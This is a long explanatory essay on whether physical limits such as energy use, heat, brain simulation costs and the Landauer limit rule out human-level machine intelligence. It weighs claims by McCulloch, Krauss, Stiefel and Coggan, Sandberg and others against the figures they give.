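# The track record of physical impossibility arguments against machine intelligence

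## What a physical impossibility argument claims and when it counts as failed

A physical impossibility argument is an argument that a law of nature, a resource limit or a fact of biology prevents machines from reaching human-level intelligence. Human-level AI means a machine that does the full range of human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Many authors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean roughly the same thing. Scientists and philosophers have made physical impossibility arguments since the 1940s. Some rest on engineering quantities such as heat, electricity or the size of a transistor. Others rest on claims about living bodies, theorems of mathematical logic, or quantum effects inside nerve cells.

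The case against perpetual-motion machines is a respectable model for impossibility arguments. Physicists reject every design without studying the drawings, because conservation of energy rules out the whole class. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) quotes two critics of AI, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who liken AGI to a perpetual-motion machine. He also quotes two AI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who reply that well-established laws rule out perpetual motion, while AGI looks possible "by all known science".

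### The form of the argument

Most of these arguments have two premises. The requirement premise is a claim about how much of something (energy, computation, some special kind of physics) intelligence needs. The supply premise is a claim about how much of it machines can ever have. If the requirement exceeds the supply, human-level AI is impossible.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer argues that a mind has to store 10^15 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), that a machine needs a gram of copper to hold each bit, and that the world's mines can never deliver more than 10^14 grams. The machine would need ten times the available copper, a shortfall of one order of magnitude, so the engineer concludes that human-level AI is impossible.

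The argument's logic is valid, but its numbers are doubtful. The engineer may have arrived at 10^15 by counting parts of a brain without asking how many of them are needed for thinking. The figure of one gram per bit describes the memory on sale that year. The limit on mining matters only as long as memory is made from the mined material.

Real arguments mostly concern energy and computation. Physicists measure energy in joules and power, the rate of using energy, in watts; one watt is one joule per second. An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. That is about 1.7 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or about 20 watts. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, performed about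 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 million watts, about as much power as a million brains use.

The Frontier figures come from Stiefel and Coggan's *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), which also contains a real example of the two-premise form. Stiefel and Coggan estimate the power needed for superintelligence, a machine well beyond human ability. In their more optimistic case, they multiply a brain's 12 watts by 2.7 × 10^13, their estimate of how much less efficiently chips compute than brains do, and then by three for the margin of superiority. This gives a requirement of 9.7 × 10^14 watts. They take the supply to be the generating capacity of the United States, 1.2 × 10^12 watts. Without the factor of three, for a machine equal to one person, the requirement is still about 270 times that capacity.

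### Four strengths of conclusion

Authors use "impossible" for conclusions of very different strength. The strongest is that a law of nature or mathematics forbids human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend a conclusion of this strength in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They claim that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence, and call this conclusion "modal and universal". They argue that human beings are complex systems, and that no mathematical model can capture the behaviour of such systems well enough for a computer to reproduce it. Rapaport, writing about their earlier book, objects that they show at most that nobody now knows a method for modelling such systems, and then conclude that no method can exist. He wants a proof of the stronger claim, like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but he finds none.

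Even a genuine physical law may be irrelevant to the case. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a related argument, that physical limits will block very fast economic growth this century. The paper accepts that limits such as the speed of light must stop growth at some point, but rates the argument as weak because people use only around 0.01% of the energy that reaches the Earth. An argument against AI from physical law needs to show both that a limit exists and that AI would have to come close to it.

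A more modest conclusion is that present technology cannot do it. Stiefel and Coggan say explicitly that they believe superintelligence is impossible on present-day semiconductors, but that they do not believe it is impossible in principle. Their claim therefore does not cover a machine built on a different kind of chip. Others argue that no affordable technology could do it. In the copper example, a machine that used up half the world's supply would break no physical law, but nobody would pay for it.

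The remaining kind of conclusion is that human-level AI will not arrive by a given date. The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued this way in 2015. He estimated that a computer with the capability of a human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts (10^13 watts), while the brain draws 10 watts. Closing that gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take about forty doublings in efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) quotes Krauss and replies that the energy used per operation had been halving every 1.57 years, which shortens the estimate to 63 years. The choice of doubling time moves the date by more than half a century, and neither estimate gives any reason to think the machine impossible.

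### Three targets

Impossibility arguments also differ in whether they concern a machine's performance, its internal processes or its consciousness. A machine matches human performance if it produces equally good results from the same inputs. It emulates a brain if it copies the brain's internal processes. Whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, is a separate question. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, covers performance but not consciousness. Rapaport thinks that many AI researchers, if not most, aim for performance and have no interest in copying the brain in detail.

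A physical impossibility argument may be right about emulating a brain but wrong about matching its performance. Stiefel and Coggan derive their efficiency factor from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. A supercomputer took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in a piece of cortex. Even if their figure is right for emulation on such hardware, it applies to intelligence only if a machine must carry out the same amount of computation as the brain, without necessarily copying its structure. Stiefel and Coggan assume this, and allow that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000.

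The argument depends entirely on that premise, and Sandberg gives reasons to doubt it. A standard detailed model of a nerve cell takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13, and it may be enough to produce the right behaviour. Doing a task without simulating nerve cells at all can reduce the computation even more. A person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer needs microseconds because it handles the items directly. Nobody knows how much of human thought could be simplified in this way, so the computation needed to simulate a brain is a poor guide to how much a machine would need to match its abilities.

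Consciousness causes a similar confusion. In the passage Sandberg quotes, Krauss moves within a few lines from "thinking computers" to machines "competitive with consciousness" and then to the mind's storage and processing capability. Sandberg answers that consciousness is probably irrelevant to getting things done. An argument against machine consciousness, such as one that starts from the living body, could be entirely correct without ruling out a machine that does everybody's job.

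### The brain as an existence proof

Critics of impossibility arguments often point to the brain, a physical system that is intelligent and runs on about 20 watts. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) repeats that figure. *Making BREAD*, a 2019 paper on brain-inspired AI, uses the phrase "existence proof" and compares the brain's power consumption to that of a ceiling fan at low speed.

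The reply is decisive against claims that a law of nature forbids physical objects from having human intelligence, because the human brain is a physical object that already has it. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence as such cannot require more than that. Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts can only describe one way of building a mind, with the computers of his day.

The 20-watt figure leaves out the rest of the body and the years spent learning, but including them changes the energy comparison little. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a growing group of researchers who doubt that intelligence lies wholly in the brain, since many abstract concepts seem to depend on bodily experience. This matters a good deal for how to build a mind, but a whole person still runs on only 80 to 100 watts, because the brain takes 20 to 25% of the body's energy. Twenty years of learning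 at 20 watts takes about 13 billion joules, which Frontier used in ten minutes.

The existence proof does not show that silicon can do the job, or that people can build a machine that does. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by looking at an existing one. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not the smallest number that would do. If the old bridge is steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks do the work of a given amount of steel. The brain is like the steel bridge because it is made of different parts from a computer. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, but he warns that the software "may be very hard to create". Evolution's success does not settle how hard the task is either, because anyone who asks the question must live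 on a planet where evolution succeeded.

Some defenders of AI extend the reply with the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a conjecture that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and conclude that a computer can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists themselves, raise two good objections. Nobody has proved the principle, and applying it would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. But both objections concern particle-by-particle emulation, so they do not rule out a machine that reaches the same performance another way. According to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith reject every such alternative in their book, treating as closed a question he considers open.

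### The scoring rule

There are four possible verdicts on an argument. A working machine of the kind the argument rules out refutes the conclusion. Evidence may instead refute a premise, which leaves the conclusion unsupported, though it might still be true for some other reason. In the invented example, a memory that held a bit in a millionth of a gram of copper would refute a premise. If neither has happened, the argument is still untested. Finally, the claim that the machine can never be built may fail while a real limit on its cost or timing remains. A single argument can earn two verdicts, for instance when one premise turns out false but the rest still sets a useful limit on electricity costs.

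A fair assessment judges authors by what they ruled out and how strongly. A machine that writes good novels does not refute someone who denied only that machines could be conscious, and a chip from 2026 does not refute a claim about the chips of 2015.

One machine can refute a "never" claim, but waiting cannot confirm it, because the machine might still be built later. Only a proof from established laws could confirm it. Landgrebe and Smith accept a version of this point when they concede that flaws in the tests AI companies use, which take up much of their paper, cannot establish a universal claim. A list of past "never" claims will therefore contain refuted ones and open ones, but none confirmed by the passage of time, however good the arguments were. Claims with dates are easier to judge. Krauss's 120 years end in 2135, and he could turn out to be right.

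### What machines can do in December 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. It uses 240 projects, most from freelancers, in 23 categories of work that include architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which lists 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

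Landgrebe and Smith object that test questions leak into the data companies use to train their models. This is a fair objection to several well-known tests, but it is weaker here because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private. The index has other limits, since it leaves out physical labour and projects that require dealing with people. The human score is also not quite 100%, because a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short of the first on some projects.

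Results on other tasks are uneven. Anthropic reports that the same model scores 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, and 89.3% on a test of operating a computer. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The model scores 64.9% on robot tasks, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, but only in simulation, and it still fails on more than half of the freelance projects. No machine yet does the full range of human intellectual work. Working systems may therefore have already refuted an argument that machines could never have a particular skill, but if an argument denied them the full range, only its premises can have been refuted so far.

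## Arguments from size, heat and electricity use

Electronic computers in the 1940s used vacuum tubes, glass valves with a heated wire inside, as switches. In 1949 the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch, who had worked out a logical calculus of nerve signals with Walter Pitts, compared these computers with the brain. He treated a nerve cell as a relay, a switch that either fires or does not, and estimated that a human head holds about ten billion of them. He wrote that a tube computer with as many relays would not fit into a large building and would need Niagara Falls for power and the Niagara River for cooling.

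### Niagara Falls and the vacuum tube

The sum is easy to redo from published figures for ENIAC, the American army's wartime computer. According to Archive of the Present, it had around 18,000 tubes and used 150 kilowatts, or about 8.3 watts per tube. The University of New Mexico gives 200 kilowatts, or about 11 watts per tube. A 1949 magazine article, reprinted by The Past Presented, gives 80 kilowatts for the heated wires alone. At the middle figure of 150 kilowatts, ten billion tubes would need about 83 gigawatts (83 billion watts).

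The Niagara River carries roughly 6,000 cubic metres of water a second over a drop of about 50 metres, which could supply about 3 gigawatts. McCulloch therefore underestimated the power his vacuum-tube machine would need, which was nearly thirty times that amount. The river could have cooled the machine, but the water would have warmed by three or four degrees. He also underestimated the machine's size. ENIAC filled a room of 30 by 50 feet, and enough copies to hold ten billion tubes would cover 77 square kilometres, which is more than the area of Manhattan.

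By 2016, in Sandberg's round figures, a graphics chip (a processor that does many calculations at once) had about ten billion transistors and drew around a hundred watts. It had one transistor for each of McCulloch's relays, and each transistor used roughly a billionth of a tube's power. Such a chip runs at about a billion clock cycles a second. If one transistor in a hundred switches in each cycle, each switching takes about 10^-15 joules. McCulloch's nerve cells fire some 20 times a second on average, and ten billion transistors switching at that rate would use a fifth of a milliwatt.

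This comparison favors the transistor, because a nerve cell does more than switch. McCulloch noted that as many as a thousand nerve endings on a large cell together determine whether it fires. A fairer count is one arithmetic operation per input per pulse, or 2 × 10^14 operations a second. Sandberg lists Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics chip of the time, at 6.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s on 250 watts, or 4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP. At that rate the brain-sized machine needs 8 kilowatts, which is 400 times what a brain uses but a ten-millionth of what the tubes needed.

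McCulloch did not mean his comparison as a proof of impossibility. He wrote that engineers could not hope to compete with nature until they could print a tube's electrodes on plastic, with films one molecule thick between them. He called the transistor, then very new, the most exciting parallel. Although he expected brain-like machines to take "a long time", he opened a 1955 symposium on them by saying that their theoretical possibility was not in question, because the brain was already a working example (History of Information, *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain*, 2014).

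Examples of anyone using the comparison as a proof are harder to find. The well-known sceptics of the time gave other reasons. Howard Aiken, who built Harvard's early computers, said in The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) that computers "can't think any more than a stone", partly because a mathematician had to break each problem into steps before the machine could start. The computer builders in Time's *The Thinking Machine* complained about poor memories, not about electricity. Mundy Peale, president of the aircraft maker Republic Aviation, came closer in the early 1960s, though he too was listing conditions for success. He told a committee that pilots had nothing to worry about until someone built a computer the size of a grapefruit that ran on a tenth of a volt, cost $100 or less and stored 10,000 times as much as the largest machines of the day.

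The closest modern counterpart is the 10-terawatt estimate that Krauss (2015) gave in *What, Me Worry?*, along with a waiting time of 120 years. He also wrote that, logistics aside, he could imagine "no other impediment in principle" to a self-aware machine. None of these people claimed that electricity use ruled out thinking machines forever. Such a claim would have relied on the power consumption of a component that was already becoming obsolete.

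### Power density and the end of faster clocks

Heat became a problem again around 2001, this time inside the chip. In IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*, Patrick Gelsinger, Intel's chief of architecture, warned that by 2010 chips would have "thermal densities that are greater than a nuclear reactor". The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported that chips on the same design path would match the surface of the Sun by 2015. Zhirnov (2003) reproduces an Intel chart in which the power per square centimetre of successive processors rises towards levels marked for a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the Sun.

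The chart shows power density (power per area), not temperature. A chip with a reactor's power density can stay cool if something removes the heat fast enough. Gelsinger worried that nobody knew how to cool a 5,000-watt chip and that nobody would want to buy one.

Until then, chips had not become hotter as transistors shrank. Borkar notes in *A VLSI System Perspective for Microprocessors Beyond 100 nm* that processor performance rose by five orders of magnitude in three decades, while falling energy per operation kept the heat within limits. This followed from a scaling rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues set out in 1974. A transistor that switches on every cycle uses power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers reduce its length, width and voltage by a factor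 of 1.4, its capacitance falls by the same factor, V² halves, and the frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the power per square centimetre stays the same.

The rule broke down when the voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when the voltage on it passes a threshold, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold. But some current leaks through when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. By the early 2000s, further voltage cuts would have wasted more power than they saved. If engineers shrink the transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 again but keep the voltage the same, the fall in capacitance and the rise in frequency cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before in half the space, so the power density doubles.

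In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) projected that if the trends of the time continued, transistor counts and frequency would double every two years, while chips would grow by 14% and voltage would hardly fall. The resulting chips would use far too much power for any practical purpose, so he concluded that "business as usual" could not continue.

He was right about that. Clock frequency had been rising by about 40% a year, according to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz version of its Pentium 4 and turned to chips with more than one processor. Naffziger (2006) wrote in *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* that the increases "have leveled off" and listed power limits among the causes. Another decade at 40% a year would have taken chips from 4 gigahertz to more than 100. Gelsinger had underestimated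 the problem. The paper in which he warned about heat also forecast 20 to 30 gigahertz for 2010, and no mass-market processor has come near that.

Total computation kept growing anyway, largely through a remedy Gelsinger had proposed, which was to replace one large processor with several smaller ones. He cited an observation by his colleague Fred Pollack that a processor with twice the area performs only about 1.4 times as well. Two ordinary processors in the same area do nearly twice the work, provided the work can be split between them. They can also run more slowly at a lower voltage, and because power depends on the square of the voltage, each operation then uses less energy. The Titan X has about 3,000 arithmetic units running at around one gigahertz, a quarter of the speed Intel abandoned in 2004. Together they do six trillion operations a second, compared with the one trillion Gelsinger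 had forecast for 2010.

Splitting the work does not help with a task in which each step depends on the one before. But neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions that do not depend on each other's results, so they suit parallel chips very well. Gelsinger anticipated this kind of use, listing speech recognition, computer vision and "knowledge processing" among the uses for parallel hardware.

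He was not arguing against machine intelligence, but a forecaster in 2004 who believed that more computation required faster clocks would have been right about clock speeds and wrong to conclude that growth in computing was over. Around the same time, the Hot Chips keynote *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)* called power problems "neither new nor fundamental" and pointed out that Gordon Moore had asked in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components. The keynote was right that the problems were not new, but only half right that they were not fundamental, because the limit on clock speed has now lasted for more than twenty years.

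### The power needed to simulate a brain

Stiefel and Coggan made the most explicit modern version of the argument in 2023. They start from a Blue Brain simulation in which a supercomputer drawing 270 kilowatts modelled ten million mouse nerve cells, and they scale the power up by the number of cells. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many cells and would take 2.7 megawatts, and a human brain has a thousand times as many as a mouse brain and would take 2.7 gigawatts. They then multiply by about 30,000, because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time.

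They then multiply by eight billion, because they think a superintelligence would have to outdo all of humanity. They also multiply by their factor of three for superiority, which comes from the difference in brain size between people and chimpanzees. The result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output and more than six trillion times the generating capacity of the United States.

They put a human brain's power use at 12 watts and wrongly give 2.7 gigawatts as 900 million times that, when it is 225 million times. Correcting the error cuts the power needed to simulate one human brain in real time by a factor of four, to 8 × 10^13 watts. That is still almost 70 times American generating capacity, so the conclusion does not depend on the error.

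The factor of eight billion is much harder to defend. Stiefel and Coggan say that ten people working together do not think ten times as much as one, and that they will not try to find the right multiplier, yet they use the full population. To surpass humanity, a machine would have to get better results than humanity does, without having to reproduce all human activity, such as every commute and conversation.

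Stiefel and Coggan also softened their wording between versions. Their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a "hard limit" that "will prevent" superintelligence on present-day chips. The published paper describes superintelligence as "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" on current computer architectures. They suggest large organic molecules as a possible way around the problem, much as McCulloch had pointed to the transistor.

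The single-brain figure assumes that the computer is about as efficient as the one in the simulation and that an intelligent machine must do as much computation as the simulation does. The paper itself contains evidence against the first assumption. The Blue Brain run performed about 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, while Frontier performs 8 × 10^10, fifteen times as many. At Frontier's efficiency, simulating one brain in real time needs 5.5 × 10^12 watts, though Frontier might not reach its rated speed on a brain simulation, which moves a great deal of data in and out of memory. The paper allows that leaving out biological detail might reduce the requirement by a further factor of 1,000, but says this would not solve the energy problem. With both changes, the requirement falls from many times the country's electricity supply to 5.5 gigawatts, which is less than half a percent of American capacity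 and about the output of a few large power stations.

The assumption about computation matters more. Stiefel and Coggan defend it by comparing a car with an ox. The two work differently, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same energy either way. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because on a level road nearly all of that energy goes into friction, which engineers try to reduce with better wheels and smoother roads.

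They also reject "shortcuts" through clever programming and say that success in limited domains is not evidence of equal intelligence. If equal intelligence means equal computation, the premise is true by definition, but it has no bearing on what a machine that computes less could do. A program that did everybody's job with a millionth of the arithmetic would not count as equally intelligent under that definition.

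Physics also gives a reason to think that the simulation does far more computation than the brain. Scaled up to a human brain in real time, it performs 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, allows an organ running on 12 watts at body temperature at most about 4 × 10^21 erasures a second. The simulation therefore does about a hundred times as many operations as the brain can erase bits, and a single FLOP on an ordinary chip erases many bits. Unless the brain computes mostly without erasing information, which seems unlikely in warm and noisy tissue, most of the simulation's arithmetic has no counterpart in the brain. The simulation uses that arithmetic to solve equations for the behavior of ions and molecules, which the brain does not have to calculate.

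### Whether the material matters

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued from energy use against substrate independence, the broader thesis that a mind can run on any material that supports the right computation. He reasons that real-world information processing depends on energy, and that energy use depends on the material, so information processing depends on the material too. In his view, proofs that all general-purpose computers can compute the same things do not establish substrate independence, because the idealised machines in those proofs need no power and have unlimited time. Two real machines could compute the same function even if one used a million times as much electricity as the other.

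He supports this with biology, citing one account that our ancestors could feed such a large brain, which uses a lot of energy, only after they learned to cook. He also points to neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells. These chips use much less energy than ordinary chips for some tasks.

Thagard grants that the inference is not strictly deductive, claims only that substrate independence fails in some important cases, and says outright that the argument does not make AI impossible. His doubts are mainly about uploading minds to computers and about machine consciousness. Within those limits, much of the argument is sound, because the material does affect how much energy a machine needs, sometimes enormously. But a higher energy requirement prevents a machine from working only when it exceeds what people can supply or will pay for. Thagard's own example of a hopeless material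 is toilet paper. A neural network built from it would be too slow and fragile to be useful, which is plainly not true of one built from silicon.

He also cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart, who build large brain models, that conventional computers would draw half a gigawatt to run a neural network the size of a human brain. Stiefel and Coggan's corrected figure, also for a brain-sized network on conventional hardware, is 160,000 times higher. A good part of the gap must come from differences in how much of each nerve cell the modellers include.

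### What the brain's energy use implies

Sandberg's 2016 essay, which began as a blog post in reply to Krauss, is the best answer to this group of arguments. He agrees that energy has shaped the brain. Keeping nerve cells and their supporting cells charged and ready takes 38% of its energy, while firing takes only about 13%. The brain has too little energy to fire more than about 1% of its nerve cells at once, so it probably represents things with small numbers of active cells. But these are facts about an organ made of living cells, which has to grow from the inside and run on sugar. He argues that it is a mistake to assume that a machine needs the same energy as a person for the same mental task.

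The brain's low power use also supports the case for machine intelligence, because it limits how much computation the brain can be doing. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated this limit in 1989, as Sandberg describes. A nerve pulse jumps along its fibre between gaps in the insulation, and each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Using 10 watts, a brain can make 2 × 10^15 jumps a second, and Merkle put its capacity at between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. He concluded in *Brain limits* that engineers would soon build hardware that could do more, although "the software remains a major challenge".

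Sandberg also works backwards from Krauss's 10 terawatts. At a billionth of a joule per operation, which he took as typical of graphics chips, that much power allows 10^22 operations a second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. He thought the figure was hard to reconcile with what computers could already do. Graphics chips could transcribe speech fairly well in 2015, and transcribing speech is a small part of what a brain does, but surely more than a hundred-billionth.

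Sandberg writes that an energy estimate of this kind will give "any answer you want", depending on how many operations one assumes. The table below keeps the hardware fixed at the Titan X's 4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP and changes only the assumed computation. The 10^15 in the second row is Carlsmith's figure. The 10^18 is the median of several estimates that the research group AI Impacts had collected by 2015.

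| Assumption about one human brain | FLOP/s | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion relays with a thousand inputs each | 2 × 10^14 | 8 kilowatts |
| Probably enough to match performance | 10^15 | 40 kilowatts |
| Median of estimates in 2015 | 10^18 | 40 megawatts |
| Implied by Krauss's 10 terawatts | 10^22 | 400 gigawatts |
| Blue Brain simulation at human scale, in real time | 4.4 × 10^23 | 18 terawatts |

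For the same hardware, the results range from the power used by a few kitchen ovens to several times the world's electricity generation. Almost all of the disagreement about energy therefore comes from disagreement about how much computation is needed.

Sandberg acknowledges that other systems doing the same mental tasks might be far more or far less efficient than the brain. He writes that people cannot say how much computation intelligence needs until they understand it. His reply therefore shows that nobody had established that human-level AI needs a lot of energy, not that it needs little. His 2016 examples of machines using less energy than people were limited to narrow tasks, such as sorting lists and recognising objects.

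### The power that AI systems use in 2026

The research group Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the largest AI data centre in operation has 946 megawatts for its computers. On Stiefel and Coggan's corrected figures, a computer equivalent of one human brain would need about 86,000 sites of that size. Even with the largest site to itself, the agent that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index could use only about 1/86,000 of that power.

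A machine can therefore do a good deal of skilled work without the computation needed to simulate a brain, so the requirement premise is false for that work. Stiefel and Coggan could answer that they excluded limited domains in advance, and the same agent still fails on more than half of the projects. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so their conclusion about it remains untested. But defending that conclusion requires a new reason to believe that the remaining abilities, unlike the ones machines already have, require tens of thousands of data centres per person.

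Present AI is still less energy-efficient than a brain. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the gap at orders of magnitude, with the caveat that such comparisons mean little unless they state clearly what they include. The result depends heavily on whether one compares power or the energy used to finish a job. A professional who spends 28.9 hours on a project, the average in the Remote Labor Index, uses about 2.9 kilowatt-hours of food energy, at 100 watts for the whole body. A computer drawing 10 kilowatts uses a hundred times as much power, but if it finished the same project in 17 minutes, it would use no more energy, excluding what it took to train the model and educate the professional.

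## The Landauer limit and what it rules out

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy a device must use to erase one bit of information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed it in 1961. Unlike the power figures for vacuum tubes and graphics chips, it cannot be made out of date by new hardware, because it follows from the laws of thermodynamics and holds for any device that erases information. The limit is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

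### From one bit to kT ln 2

A simple model of a one-bit memory is a box with a single gas particle inside and a removable wall across the middle. The memory stores a 0 if the particle is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 by a procedure that works whichever value it held.

Before the erasure, the particle could be in either half of the box. Afterwards it can only be in the left half, so the erasure halves the number of possible states. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states. Halving W lowers ln W by ln 2, so the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy.

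Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall, so when a bit is erased the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T adds Q/T of entropy, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes this as little more than the definition of temperature rewritten, because temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

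A device could reach the limit by removing the wall and slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the particle has only the left half to move in. The particle exerts a pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume, so halving the volume slowly takes exactly kT ln 2 of work, and a faster push takes more. The particle passes this energy to the walls as heat.

The derivation assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. A memory that holds a 0 nine times out of ten has less entropy to lose, so the minimum energy for erasing it is 0.47 times as large. In general, the minimum is kT times the drop in entropy. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews work on memories whose two states take up different amounts of room, and reports erasures that used less than kT ln 2. These results agree with the second law, because the entropy also falls by less. The minimum applies to erasing,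 as *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) stresses, and storing a bit has no minimum energy.

### Laboratory tests

For fifty years nobody could measure heat as small as the Landauer limit. Bérut and colleagues published the first test in Nature in 2012, and *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the experiment. The team used a laser to give a microscopic bead in water two resting places with a barrier between them, so its position stored one bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. They then calculated the heat released into the water from the bead's path. Quick erasures released well over the limit. As the team slowed the procedure, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

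Other groups have since tested the principle with magnetic bits, a single atom, superconducting circuits and other devices listed in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026).

A recent experiment came close to the limit with a very different kind of memory, a vortex in a superconductor, which is a tiny whirlpool of current. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied vortices in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvins, where each could hop between two neighbouring resting places. They pushed a vortex back and forth with an oscillating current and calculated the work from how far its movement lagged behind the push. At the best site, the work done in a full cycle was about four times the Landauer limit for that temperature. This did not test erasure, because a steady back-and-forth push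 does not reset a bit to a chosen value. The team simulated erasure instead, and estimated that it would take energy within a factor of ten of the limit.

The limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvins than at room temperature, but cooling does not get around it. Even a perfect refrigerator has to release 71 joules into a warm room for every joule of heat it takes from something that cold. This brings the total heat released back to exactly kT ln 2 at room temperature, and real refrigerators release more. Amir (2026) therefore warns in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration considerably shrinks the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over present chips.

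### How far present chips are from the limit

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy compares the Landauer limit with the energy use of Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts. Each FLOP takes 3 × 10^-12 joules, about a billion times the limit. Nvidia rates its B200, a newer chip that many AI data centres use in 2026, at about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers on 1,000 watts. That is 4.5 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, or about 150 million times the limit.

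This comparison exaggerates the waste, because a FLOP erases far more than one bit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital circuits for multiplying two n-bit numbers erase 8n² bits, which is 2,048 for 16-bit numbers. By that estimate, the B200 uses roughly 75,000 times the Landauer limit per erased bit. Published figures for the gap vary widely, partly for this reason. Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) gives "more than a thousand" per erased bit, while Carlsmith gives 100,000 to a million.

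Much of the gap comes from the need for reliability. Transistors need signals far stronger than thermal noise, and an ordinary chip dissipates a signal's whole energy as heat each time it switches. Running faster also takes more energy. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) gives a formula in which the extra heat from erasing a bit is inversely proportional to the time allowed. Slowing down does not always help in practice, because the same paper cites measurements on real memory cells in which heat rose with the length of the operation, presumably because current leaked through the cells the whole time.

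The limit leaves much room for machine intelligence. Suppose a computer performs 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a brain, and each FLOP erases 2,048 bits. At the Landauer limit, this computer would run on six milliwatts, less than a thousandth of the power a brain uses.

### Computing without erasing

The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle release even less heat. Ordinary logic erases information constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs a 1 only if both its input bits are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps its inputs and writes the answer into a blank bit, so the computer can run the step backwards.

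The drawback is that intermediate results pile up, and erasing them would release the heat that the computer had avoided releasing. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, solved this by having the computer work out the answer, copy it into blank memory and then run the whole computation in reverse, which returns the workspace to its blank starting state. According to Riedel, a version that Bennett published in 1989 takes at most two or three times as long as an ordinary computation and needs only modest extra memory.

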